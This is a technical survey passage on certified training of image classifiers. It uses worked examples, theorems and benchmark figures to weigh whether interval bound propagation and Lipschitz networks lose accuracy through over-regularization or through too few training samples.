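# Underfitting, over-regularization and sample complexity in certifiably trained networks

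## Certified training, lost accuracy and how to tell underfitting from overfitting

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a program can later prove, for a given input, that no small change to the input will change the network's answer. Such a proof is usually impossible for ordinary image classifiers, because an attacker can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make the classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training, a common defence, searches for such alterations during training and trains the network on them. This makes attacks much harder but provides no proof, since a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed. Certified training provides proofs, but its networks make far more mistakes on unaltered images than standard networks do.

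There are two competing explanations for why certified training lowers accuracy. One is underfitting, where the training losses constrain the weights so tightly that the network cannot fit even its training images. The other is a form of overfitting, where the network fits its training images robustly but would need far more of them than researchers usually have to be robust on new images. Looser losses would address the first problem and more images the second, but you cannot tell from test accuracy, the number that papers report, which explanation is right.

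### Radius, robust accuracy and certified accuracy

The radius ε is the size of the largest input change under which the prediction must stay the same. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. In the maximum norm, ε = 2/255 allows every pixel value to change at once by up to two steps on the usual 255-step colour scale. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

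Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the radius. Researchers cannot compute robust accuracy directly for a network of realistic size, because there are infinitely many possible changes and the exact problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation. They instead report certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, can prove that the correct prediction holds throughout the radius. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

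A robustness proof can fail even when the network is perfectly robust. A *complete* verifier can in principle always find either a proof or a counterexample, but it may run out of time. An *incomplete* verifier is fast because it uses approximate bounds, but these may be too loose to prove a true property. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that robustness and the ability to prove it are logically independent. For example, a linear classifier is trivial to certify, but inputs may lie so close to its decision boundary that the certificates are worthless.

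Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that retrained the main methods under common conditions, give an idea of what certification costs. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a seven-layer convolutional network. At ε = 2/255 in the maximum norm:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27% | not given |
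| Interval bound propagation (IBP) | 67.49% | 55.99% |

So nearly 24 points of natural accuracy are gone, and for another 11.5% of the images the network gives the right answer without a proof. One might suspect the verifier for those 11.5%. But the strongest attacks in the benchmark left the same network with 56.10% accuracy, which means that its true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 55.99% and 56.10%. Almost all of the unproved images really are vulnerable. (The opposite case exists too: a network from adversarial training kept 72.41% under attack in the same benchmark, while the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images at 1,000 seconds each.)

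These figures come from a single random seed. Over three seeds, the IBP network averaged 55.32% certified accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object more broadly to reporting any single pair of numbers, because the training settings trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy. The loss occurs at every sensible setting, but its size depends partly on which setting a method's developers choose.

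### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in the network with an interval that certainly contains it. The strongest current methods for the maximum norm use this arithmetic. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that IBP could train large networks, although its bounds are loose for networks in general.

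An interval has a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, the centre is the pixel value and the radius is ε. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns them into

centre: Wμ + b, radius: |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The absolute values are there because each input may move in whichever direction does the most harm. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, acts on the two ends of the interval separately: [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3]. After the last layer there is an interval for every class score, or logit. The worst case that these intervals allow is the lowest score for the correct class together with the highest score for each of the others. If the correct class still wins, the image is certified.

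Training puts the same worst-case scores into the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This makes the loss *bound-based*, meaning that it depends on bounds over the whole region around an image instead of on the image alone. Gowal and colleagues mixed it with the natural loss in a proportion that shifted during training, and they raised the radius slowly from zero because training was unstable otherwise. They also merged the last linear layer with the subtraction of one score from another, which gives somewhat tighter bounds than bounding each score before subtracting.

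A network small enough to do by hand shows both how this works and how it fails. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The score of the correct class is h₁ + 1 and the score of the wrong class is h₂. The network is right whenever the margin

m = h₁ − h₂ + 1

is positive. At the input (2, 1) the hidden neurons have the values 3 and 1, so m = 3.

If each input can move by up to ε = 1, the first neuron has centre 3 and radius 1 + 1 = 2 before the ReLU, so its interval is [1, 5]. The second has centre 1 and also radius 2, so its interval is [−1, 3], which the ReLU cuts to [0, 3]. These intervals allow a margin as low as 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which is negative, so IBP cannot certify the prediction.

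Yet the network is robust here. When x₁ ≥ x₂, both neurons are active and the margin is 2x₂ + 1, which is at least 1 because x₂ cannot be negative. When x₁ < x₂, the second neuron is off and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 1, which is more than 3. The true minimum is therefore 1. IBP gave −1 because it combined the lowest value of h₁, at (1, 0), with the highest value of h₂, at (3, 0), although no single input produces both. Interval arithmetic keeps a range for each neuron but does not track that the neurons depend on the same inputs.

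The error in the IBP bound carries over to the loss. With two classes the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.05 at the unaltered input, 0.31 at the true worst case and 1.31 at the IBP bound. Most of the loss that gradient descent tries to reduce at this input therefore comes from the looseness of the bound. Gradient descent can reduce that part only by moving the weights towards configurations for which interval bounds are accurate. The propagation tightness τ, the true radius as a share of the IBP radius, measures how far it has gone. The underfitting diagnosis depends mainly on whether those configurations leave the network enough freedom to classify images well.

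### Lipschitz networks

Certificates in the Euclidean norm are usually constructed differently, from the network's Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses this constant and the prediction margin to derive a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that can change the network's prediction.

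If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by at most ε moves the vector of class scores by at most Lε. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·L·ε, and the worst case is one score falling while the other rises by the same amount. So no change within ε can overturn the prediction if the correct class leads every other class by more than √2·L·ε. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) gives the condition in this form. For L = 1, this condition becomes a margin above √2·ε.

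In a standard feed-forward network of linear layers and ReLUs, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Brau and colleagues explain that this bound is typically so loose for an ordinarily trained network that the certificates become tiny. A Lipschitz network avoids this problem by limiting each layer's constant to at most 1, which limits the whole network's constant to at most 1 as well. It is also trained with a loss that encourages large margins.

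The earlier hand-sized network can also be certified this way, although it wasn't designed for it. Its first layer stretches every Euclidean distance by exactly √2, and later layers don't stretch distances further, so L is at most √2. With a margin of 3, the certified radius is 3/(√2·√2) = 1.5. This certificate is exact, because the margin is zero at (2, −0.5), which is 1.5 away. The certified circle also contains the whole square that IBP failed to certify, since the square's corners are 1.41 away.

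This agreement between the norms does not hold in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corners of a box with radius 2/255 lie at a Euclidean distance of about 0.43 from its center. The usual Euclidean radius for Lipschitz networks on the same images is 36/255, or 0.14. Certified accuracies from the two literatures therefore measure different things and can't be ranked against each other.

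Lipschitz certificates can also be too conservative. Where the scores change more slowly than the constant allows, the decision boundary is farther away than the certificate guarantees. But each certificate takes only a single pass through the network, so certifying an entire training set takes little computation.

### What the training set adds

Certified error is 100% minus certified accuracy. The certified generalization gap is certified accuracy on the training set minus certified accuracy on the test set. From these definitions it follows that

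**test certified error = training certified error + certified generalization gap.**

This line is simple subtraction, and it divides the lost accuracy into the part that the network already loses on its training images and the further part that it loses on new ones. For example, two hypothetical networks could both have 55% certified accuracy on the test set, while network A has 57% on the training set and network B has 95%.

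| Invented network | Training certified error | Certified gap | Test certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 points | 2 points | 45 points |
| B | 5 points | 40 points | 45 points |

A and B would look equal in a table of test results. A underfits, since nearly all of its error is present on the training data, while B has fitted its training data but fails to generalize.

The true generalization gap is the difference between training error and error on the whole population the images come from. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns against confusing it with the gap to a finite test set. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error at 55% accuracy is about half a point, which matters for A's 2-point gap but hardly at all for B's 40-point gap.

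*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) is the main source for the claim that bound-based training underfits. It argues that accurate interval bounds require stronger restrictions on the weights than robustness does, and that these restrictions reduce accuracy. This is called *over-regularization*. It is a narrower claim than underfitting, since a network can also underfit because it has too few parameters or because the optimizer got stuck.

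Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, attribute the lost accuracy to a shortage of training data. They argue that a robust and accurate classifier exists and that current networks have the capacity to fit their training sets robustly, but that robust classification has a much higher *sample complexity*, the number of examples needed to reach a given test performance, than ordinary classification. But a year earlier, in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), the same two researchers had written that for Lipschitz networks, fitting the training data generally seemed a bigger challenge than generalizing.

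The diagnoses predict different responses to the same intervention, and this is what makes them testable.

If over-regularization is the problem, enlarging the network should raise training certified accuracy to the extent that the new parameters offer more ways of satisfying the constraint, and test accuracy should rise with it. Some ways of enlarging a network may help more than others. If the problem is too few samples, as in B, a larger network should do about as well on the test set as before. B has only 5 points of certified accuracy left to gain on the training set.

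Weaker regularization should improve A's results on both the training set and the test set. This improvement has a limit because the same constraints make the proofs possible, and at some point loosening them makes the network more accurate but harder to certify. For B, weaker regularization should mostly widen the gap between training and test accuracy, with test accuracy flat or falling.

A and B differ most in how they respond to more training data. A cannot fit the images it already has, so it will not fit ten times as many, and its test accuracy should stall near 57%, a gain of about two points at best. B could gain up to 40 points in test accuracy. Its training accuracy may even drop as that happens, because a larger set is harder to fit.

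A rise in test accuracy is weak evidence for either underfitting or overfitting unless training accuracy is also reported. Relaxing the loss might raise test accuracy by improving the fit to the training data or by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy, and only the first would support over-regularization. A network can also have both problems at once, with 20 points of training error and a 20-point gap. The diagnosis may well differ between IBP networks in the maximum norm and Lipschitz networks in the Euclidean norm.

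### How the measurement goes wrong

The identity holds only if the same verifier certifies both the training and test sets, which takes a lot of compute for bound-based training. In Mao and colleagues' CTBENCH experiments, certifying the CIFAR-10 test images for the IBP network at 2/255 took about a day and a half, using a method that ran MN-BaB, a complete verifier, on whatever faster bounds could not prove. The training set has five times as many images. Certifying the training set with IBP alone and the test set with the better verifier would save time, but the gap would then include the difference between the verifiers.

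For networks from plain IBP training, the slack is moderate. In CTBENCH, IBP proved 54.22% of the test images and the full procedure 55.99%, a difference already as large as A's whole gap. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues had found a larger difference for one network at the same radius, with a certified error of 55.88% by IBP and 49.98% by an exact solver. For MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with an adversarial one, IBP alone proved 0.62% and the full procedure 64.41%, so a training figure from IBP would make such a network look as if it had learned nothing.

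Data augmentation can cause an error just as large. Most networks are trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image, and training accuracy is lower on those copies than on the originals. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, has a similar effect if it stays on when accuracy is measured. Prach and Lampert reduced CIFAR-10 to its 16 directions of greatest variance and found that Lipschitz networks reached 64% certified accuracy on the training set with augmentation and 97% without it. Someone who saw only the 64% would diagnose underfitting. Augmentation also acts as extra data, which is why Béthune, Boissin and colleagues left it out when they varied the size of the training set in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021).

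The choice of which network to report also affects the gap. Accuracy fluctuates between epochs (passes over the training data), so picking the epoch with the best test score inflates that score and shrinks the gap. It may also mean stopping before the network has had time to fit its training set, so that a network that was becoming B is reported as something closer to A. Picking the best seed also inflates the test score, and according to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers on certified training reported the best of three seeds.

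Their own benchmark illustrates a subtler version. They found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly, so they searched for an additional weight penalty that made training and validation performance roughly match. This is a sensible way to get good networks, but because they tuned the penalty to shrink the gap between training and validation performance, the small gap that remains is poor evidence that generalization was never a problem.

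Finally, papers often report training and test accuracy only on unaltered images, and a small gap in this natural accuracy can hide a large gap in certified accuracy. Suppose a Lipschitz network gives every training image a margin just above √2·ε and every test image a positive margin just below √2·ε. Natural accuracy is then 100% on both sets, but certified accuracy is 100% on the training set and 0% on the test set.

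## The case that bound-based losses over-regularize

The case for over-regularization rests on errors like the one in IBP's bounds for the hand-sized network above, and on how training changes the weights to remove those errors. Mao and colleagues make this case in a series of theorems and experiments. For the revised version of their paper, they formalized all the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a mistake in the derivations is unlikely. These checks don't establish whether the assumptions hold for the networks that people train, and most of the theorems concern a simplified kind of network.

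### Why interval bounds are loose

A deep linear network is a simplified network made of weight matrices with no ReLUs in between. It computes a single linear function however many layers it has, so its exact output range is easy to calculate. Interval bound propagation (IBP) still computes bounds layer by layer and makes the same kind of error as in a ReLU network.

Take two layers, W1 followed by W2, and let each input j move by up to ε_j. A move of input j changes output i by (W2·W1)_ij times the size of the move, and in the worst case the contributions add up in absolute value:

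exact radius: |W2·W1|ε.

IBP gets |W1|ε for the hidden neurons and passes these radii through the second layer:

IBP radius: |W2|·|W1|ε.

The formulas differ only in that IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, rather than after. A path runs from input j to output i through each hidden neuron k, with strength W2_ik·W1_kj. The exact radius uses |Σ_k W2_ik·W1_kj|, so paths of opposite sign cancel, whereas IBP uses Σ_k |W2_ik·W1_kj|, which adds up their magnitudes. If there are two paths with strengths 3 and −2, raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1, but IBP allows for a change of 5.

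Propagation tightness τ, the exact radius divided by the IBP radius, is 0.2 in this case. Each output has its own τ, which can never exceed 1. Doubling all the weights leaves τ unchanged because both radii grow by the same factor. The constraint on τ therefore differs from weight decay, the usual regularizer, which makes weights smaller. A network with τ = 1 may still be extremely sensitive to its input, and IBP will compute that sensitivity exactly.

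### The sign condition

Mao and colleagues call a network *propagation invariant* if the exact box and the IBP box are the same for every input box. Two linear layers have this property exactly when, for each input and output, all paths of nonzero strength between them have the same sign. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition and have long been known to make networks much less expressive. The condition is weaker than requiring non-negative weights, since a path through two negative weights is positive.

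Propagation invariance is still a strict condition. A hidden neuron connected to two inputs and two outputs provides four paths between them. Each of the four connecting weights appears in exactly two paths, so the product of the four path strengths is a square and therefore positive. If the network is propagation invariant, each entry of W2·W1 has the same sign as its paths. An even number of the four entries for these inputs and outputs must then be negative, so any three of their signs determine the fourth.

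Under this condition, if W2·W1 is a d × d matrix built from dense (all nonzero) weights, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others, one block of four at a time. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10 and 199 out of 10,000 for d = 100. The condition is even stricter with more than two layers, because more paths have to agree in sign.

In a dense propagation-invariant network, any two outputs respond either in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. With ten classes, at least five of the scores must therefore rise or fall together when any pixel changes, and only the sizes of their responses can differ. It is hard to see how a linear classifier could distinguish many kinds of object under this constraint.

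### A restriction on weights, and less clearly on functions

A 2 × 2 example supports the argument but also shows a gap in it. Let both layers have the weight matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. Their product is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], so the network doubles each input and the exact radius is 2ε. IBP uses the absolute values of the weights, which changes the product to [[2, 2], [2, 2]] and gives a radius of 4ε, so τ = 2ε/4ε = 0.5.

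Changing the two minus signs to plus signs gives τ = 1, but it makes the network easy to certify by making its output depend only on the sum of the inputs. The network therefore maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (2, 2), so its output no longer distinguishes them.

A better solution is to set the first layer to the identity matrix I, which copies its input, and the second to 2I.

| W1 | W2 | What the network does | Exact radius | IBP radius | τ |
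|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 1], [1, −1]] | [[1, 1], [1, −1]] | doubles each input | 2ε | 4ε | 0.5 |
| [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | gives twice the sum, two times over | 4ε | 4ε | 1 |
| I | 2I | doubles each input | 2ε | 2ε | 1 |

The last network computes the same function as the first, and its interval bounds are exact because its weights aren't dense. Each output depends on only one input. In the first network this is because two paths cancel, whereas the last has no second path. Any linear function W can be written with exact bounds by setting W1 = I and W2 = W, provided that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Under that condition, the sign condition rules out no linear function, but it does rule out most ways of writing one with dense weights.

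This matters because calling a network "over-regularized" is a claim about what it can fit. If training could always find the equivalent of I and 2I, high tightness would not limit what the network can fit.

A network wide enough for ordinary training may be too narrow for bound-based training. Image data often lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions, k, than there are pixels, and an ordinary linear network can compress such data through a layer of width k and reconstruct them perfectly. Mao and colleagues show that the same network enlarges boxes around the inputs. For a randomly oriented k-dimensional space and a large number of pixels, layer-by-layer propagation multiplies the box's radius by about 0.64k on average. Even the smallest box containing the true outputs grows roughly with the square root of k. For k = 100, the two factors are about 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input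 avoids this growth because it can copy the input unchanged.

### How loose a network is before training

The other reason is the starting point. Training begins from dense random weights, and for these interval bounds are very poor.

Suppose that the weights of a two-layer linear network are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. With n hidden neurons there are n paths from each input to each output, and their signs are random. A sum of n random terms with mixed signs grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n, so τ should fall like 1/√n. The exact result, for the ratio of the expected radii, is

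τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large n this is close to √(π/(2n)). At a width of 500 it gives about 0.056, so the IBP box is some 18 times too wide.

Depth loosens the bounds more than width does, because the errors multiply across layers. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has width n, τ is at most τ(n) raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). At initialization, a six-layer network of width 500 has a τ below 0.0002, so its IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide. The formula does not depend on the variance of the weights. An initialization commonly used in certified training scales the weights to keep the IBP box from growing with depth. This may well stabilize training, but it cannot make the bounds tighter relative to the true ones.

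ReLUs change little here. At the start of training, each neuron is on with probability one half, so about half of the paths remain. This raises τ by a factor that approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 in wide two-layer networks. Mao and colleagues' simulations gave 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. They also measured τ at initialization in the seven-layer convolutional network that most work on certified training uses, and again it fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

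These results concern untrained networks. They show how far IBP training has to move the weights, and suggest that it has to move them further in a deep network than in a wide one. Whether greater depth then hurts the fit to the training set is an empirical question.

### Why IBP training raises tightness

The 2 × 2 example shows the basic mechanism. The networks in the first and third rows of the table give the same output for every input, so they have the same natural loss, but the third has half the IBP radius and therefore a lower IBP loss. More generally, a pair of cancelling paths widens the IBP box without affecting the output, so removing the pair lowers the IBP loss without changing the natural loss.

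That makes higher tightness plausible, but gradient descent takes small steps, and a step that narrows the IBP box may narrow the exact box too. If both shrink in proportion, τ does not change. Mao and colleagues address this with a theorem that compares how fast the two boxes change with the weights. They split the IBP loss into the natural loss and the extra loss due to the radius, and conclude that a small gradient step on the extra part does not lower τ to first order.

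The assumptions carry a lot of the weight:

- The network is linear, and every input value lies between −1 and 1.
- Every entry of |W2·W1| is the same positive multiple τ of the corresponding entry of |W2|·|W1|, and τ varies smoothly with the weights.
- The exact entries are less responsive to the weights than the IBP entries. In relative terms, their gradients have at most c times the length, where c is below 1 and satisfies 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c, and M is the largest row sum of |W2·W1|.

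In the third assumption, M measures how far an output can move when all the inputs move by one. For M = 2, the relative gradients of the IBP entries must be at least about 5.7 times as long as those of the exact entries, and for M = 10, about 22 times. The second assumption excludes even the 2 × 2 example, where the diagonal entries of the two matrices agree and the off-diagonal entries are 0 and 2.

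The theorem is also local, covering only a single step from a network that meets the conditions, so it doesn't establish where training ends. It also leaves out the gradient of the natural loss, which might have the opposite effect. The claim that IBP training always ends up at high tightness rests on experiments, not on this theorem.

### Tightness in ReLU networks

A ReLU network has no single matrix W2·W1, because the input determines which neurons are active. But the set of active neurons normally stays the same close to a given input, so the network is linear there. Mao and colleagues define *local tightness* by deleting the inactive neurons and computing τ for the remaining linear network. This equals the ratio of the exact box's initial growth rate to the IBP box's as the radius increases from zero.

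Local tightness does not account for neurons that switch on or off within the perturbation region, as the small network with hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and margin h₁ − h₂ + 1 shows. At the input (2, 1), both neurons are on. The margin has an exact radius of 2ε and an IBP radius of 4ε, so the local tightness is 0.5. At (1, 2), the second neuron is off, so no terms cancel and the local tightness is 1. However, once ε exceeds 0.5, the second neuron can also switch off within the region around (2, 1). For ε = 1, the margin ranges from 1 to 5 and the IBP bounds are −1 and 6, so the true ratio is 4/7, or about 0.57.

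An error of that size seems to be rare in practice, since only about 1% of neurons can switch within the radii that researchers typically use. Mao and colleagues checked the measure against an exact solver on a three-layer convolutional network. On MNIST, the error was at most about 0.5% for radii up to the training radius of 0.05, and 2.2% at twice that radius. On CIFAR-10, it stayed below 0.3% for an adversarially trained network, while for an IBP-trained one the local measure was about 1.2% too high. These errors are negligible next to the differences in τ between training methods. The solver is too slow for large networks, so for those one has to assume that the approximation is equally accurate.

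### The sweep over radii

With this measure, Mao and colleagues trained the three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at maximum-norm radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. The largest radius, nearly 13/255, is well above the usual 2/255 and 8/255.

Under IBP training, τ rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, where interval bounds are almost exact. SABR, which applies IBP to a small box inside the perturbation region, also raised τ. Adversarial training barely changed τ at any radius, even though it also makes networks robust against attacks. High tightness therefore comes from putting interval bounds into the loss and isn't simply a by-product of robustness.

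The regularization that comes with high tightness greatly reduced natural accuracy. At radii up to 0.005, or about 1.3/255, it also reduced certified accuracy. At radii of 0.01 and above, the tighter networks had higher certified accuracy because many more of their predictions could be proved robust.

The case for over-regularization is strongest at the small radii. The complete verifier MN-BaB had up to 200 seconds per image, so it could still certify a network with loose interval bounds. If IBP training still lowers the number of proofs, it has made the network tighter than certification with MN-BaB required. This argument doesn't hold at the large radii, where the extra tightness increased the number of proofs by more than it reduced the number of correct predictions. A looser network might have been more accurate there but impossible to certify within the time limit.

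Even at the small radii, the sweep compares whole training methods, which differ in more than τ.

### What interval-certifiable networks can represent

If no network with tight bounds could classify images well, we would know without any training runs that bound-based losses over-regularize. The theoretical results on whether such a network can exist look contradictory at first.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that interval bounds do not limit approximation. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

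The proof builds the network by cutting the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and approximating each slice with a sum of small bumps. A ReLU clips each sum to the range of its slice, so the IBP error within a slice is at most the slice's height. The bumps are steep enough that at most four slices contribute any error.

Clipping also helps in much simpler cases. One example is the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. It can be written as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) or as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). On the interval [0, 2], IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second, because the outer ReLU removes the impossible negative values.

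Baader and colleagues conclude that for any satisfactory network, another exists that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify about as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. If training doesn't find this second network, in their view, either the architecture is too small or the optimizer has failed.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, but its construction grows exponentially with the size of the input region. The paper also showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the general problem is harder than NP-complete problems, so no efficient construction exists, even for someone who already has a robust network and only wants a version that IBP can certify. This is a worst-case result, and photographs may be easier. Still, it means that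 the existence of a tight and accurate network does not imply that training should find one. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) removes the tolerance δ for networks that compute with rounded numbers, as real computers do, and proves that interval analysis can be perfect for any rounded target function. This strengthens the existence result but does not show that such networks are easier to find.

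Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion using three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 to the positive class. The network must be provably correct around each point at every radius below 1, so the regions around neighboring points can nearly touch at −1 and 1. No ReLU network of any size or architecture can do this.

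The proof depends on the two borders, −1 and 1. A continuous function that is positive between them and negative on either side must be zero at both borders. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two different points, some interval strictly between them has an IBP output that includes that value. Here the value is zero, so IBP can't rule out a score of zero for some interval inside the positive region. A network with one hidden layer can still classify all three regions correctly, but IBP can't prove that it does.

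A second theorem drops the requirement that the regions touch but applies only to networks with one hidden layer. If points are spaced two units apart with alternating classes, and the required provable radius α is at most 1, no such network can achieve that radius on all of 2/α + 5 points (with 2/α rounded up). That is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

The optimistic theorem and the pessimistic ones are compatible. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains that the optimistic theorem concerns bounds that are precise up to an error, while the three-point impossibility result concerns exact precision. In the three-point example, if the network has to be provably right only up to a radius of 0.99, a function can stay away from zero on all three regions, and the approximation theorem then gives a network that IBP can certify.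 Mirman and colleagues' claim that their results explain the accuracy gap in practice seems too strong, since the three-point theorem needs regions that touch and the other theorem needs a single hidden layer, whereas the usual image classifiers have seven layers.

According to the 2023 paper, bounds tighter than intervals would lift the restriction only in part. For functions of one variable, IBP can be exact for every monotone piecewise linear function, but not for some convex ones, such as |x|. Methods that bound each ReLU by sloping lines can be exact for the convex ones. With two variables, no method that treats one neuron at a time can be exact even for max(x, y), whatever network computes it. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that treating several neurons jointly isn't enough either, unless one also rewrites the network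 or splits up the input region. So some loss of precision comes with convex bounds in general. However, these results are about exactness on every possible box, and certifying an image requires only the right sign of the margin on one box.

### From "tight" to "over-regularized"

This theory doesn't establish that a high τ alone means a network is over-regularized. A τ of 0.98 shows that the weights satisfy a demanding constraint, but over-regularization also requires that the network fits its training data worse because of the constraint, and that robustness didn't require it. For example, the network with weights I and 2I is perfectly tight and has lost nothing.

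The sweep meets the second requirement fairly well, since adversarial training produced robustness without tightness. But the earlier benchmark figures showed that an adversarially trained network can withstand attacks even when the verifier can't prove it robust. Some tightness is therefore needed for proofs, and only the tightness beyond that is excessive. How much is excessive depends on the verifier. A better verifier can prove more about a loose network, so the same IBP-trained network becomes more over-regularized, in this sense, as verifiers improve.

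The available correlations suggest that stronger regularization lowers accuracy, but they don't prove it. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues compared τ with certified accuracy for several certified training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one setting the relation was perfectly negative, so the looser the model, the higher its certified accuracy, and the best models had a τ close to 0. But they also found models with similar tightness and very different certified accuracy, so τ alone can't explain the differences. They use τ to measure regularization strength, which assumes the link between tightness and regularization that is in question here.

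A change of width within a single method comes closer to a controlled test. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers by IBP on MNIST, at a radius of 0.1:

| Neurons per layer | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70% | 67.71% | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42% | 73.77% | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31% | 79.89% | 0.803 |

Certified accuracy rose by 12 points while τ fell by 0.07. This is the expected result if wider networks have more ways of satisfying the constraint and so sacrifice less accuracy to do it. But a network four times as wide also has many more parameters, which would have improved a network that was simply too small. The figures are for test images, so they don't show how much of the gain came from a better fit to the training set.

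## The case that robust generalization needs more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a wide residual network, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network classified essentially all of its training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Its natural accuracy, measured without an attack, was about 87% on the test images, so its robustness generalized much less well than its natural accuracy. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the same procedure gave around 90% test accuracy under attack, with a relatively small gap between training and test accuracy.

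This network resembles the hypothetical network B, which fits its training data but fails on new data. Loose interval bounds can't explain the failure, because adversarial training doesn't use bounds in its loss. Schmidt and colleagues proposed that robustness has a higher sample complexity than accuracy, and that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. To show that such a gap can exist, they constructed a classification problem simple enough to analyse completely.

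### Two Gaussian classes

Each input in the model is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. An example of class y is yθ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where θ is an unknown vector. The length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

The noise is usually much larger than that. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about 7.4 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A single coordinate is then almost useless for telling the classes apart. But a linear classifier takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates, and with the right weights the signal in that sum grows faster than the noise.

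One example is enough to find usable weights. Multiplying the example by its label gives weights w = yx, and the classifier labels a new input by the sign of its sum weighted by w. The vector w is θ plus noise, and the noise is about σ times as long as θ. After scaling w to length 1, a new example of class +1 gets an average score of about √d/σ, compared with √d for perfect weights. The scores have a standard deviation of σ, so their average lies √d/σ² standard deviations above zero. This ratio does not shrink as d grows, because σ² grows in proportion to √d. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), the classifier's error is at most 1% with high probability.

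An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 spread over all coordinates, that sum is roughly √d. The reduction therefore grows like √d, while the average score √d/σ grows only like d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the reduction exceeds the average score even when ε is small, because thousands of small changes all lower the score.

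For example, take d = 3,072, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and set σ = 4.8. With one training example, the average score is about 11.3, which gives an error of 0.9%. An attack with ε = 0.25 lowers every score by about 11.1, which raises the error to 48%. If we instead average yx over five examples, the average score rises to 23.4. The attack still lowers every score by about 11.1, but the robust error is only 0.5%.

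### Where the √d comes from

Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. As long as the noise dominates, the average score is about √n·√d/σ. This must exceed the ε√d that the attacker can subtract from the score, so n must be larger than about ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, n must grow like ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant multiple of ε²√d examples is enough for ε up to ¼, and that one example is enough if ε is at most ¼·d^(−1/4).

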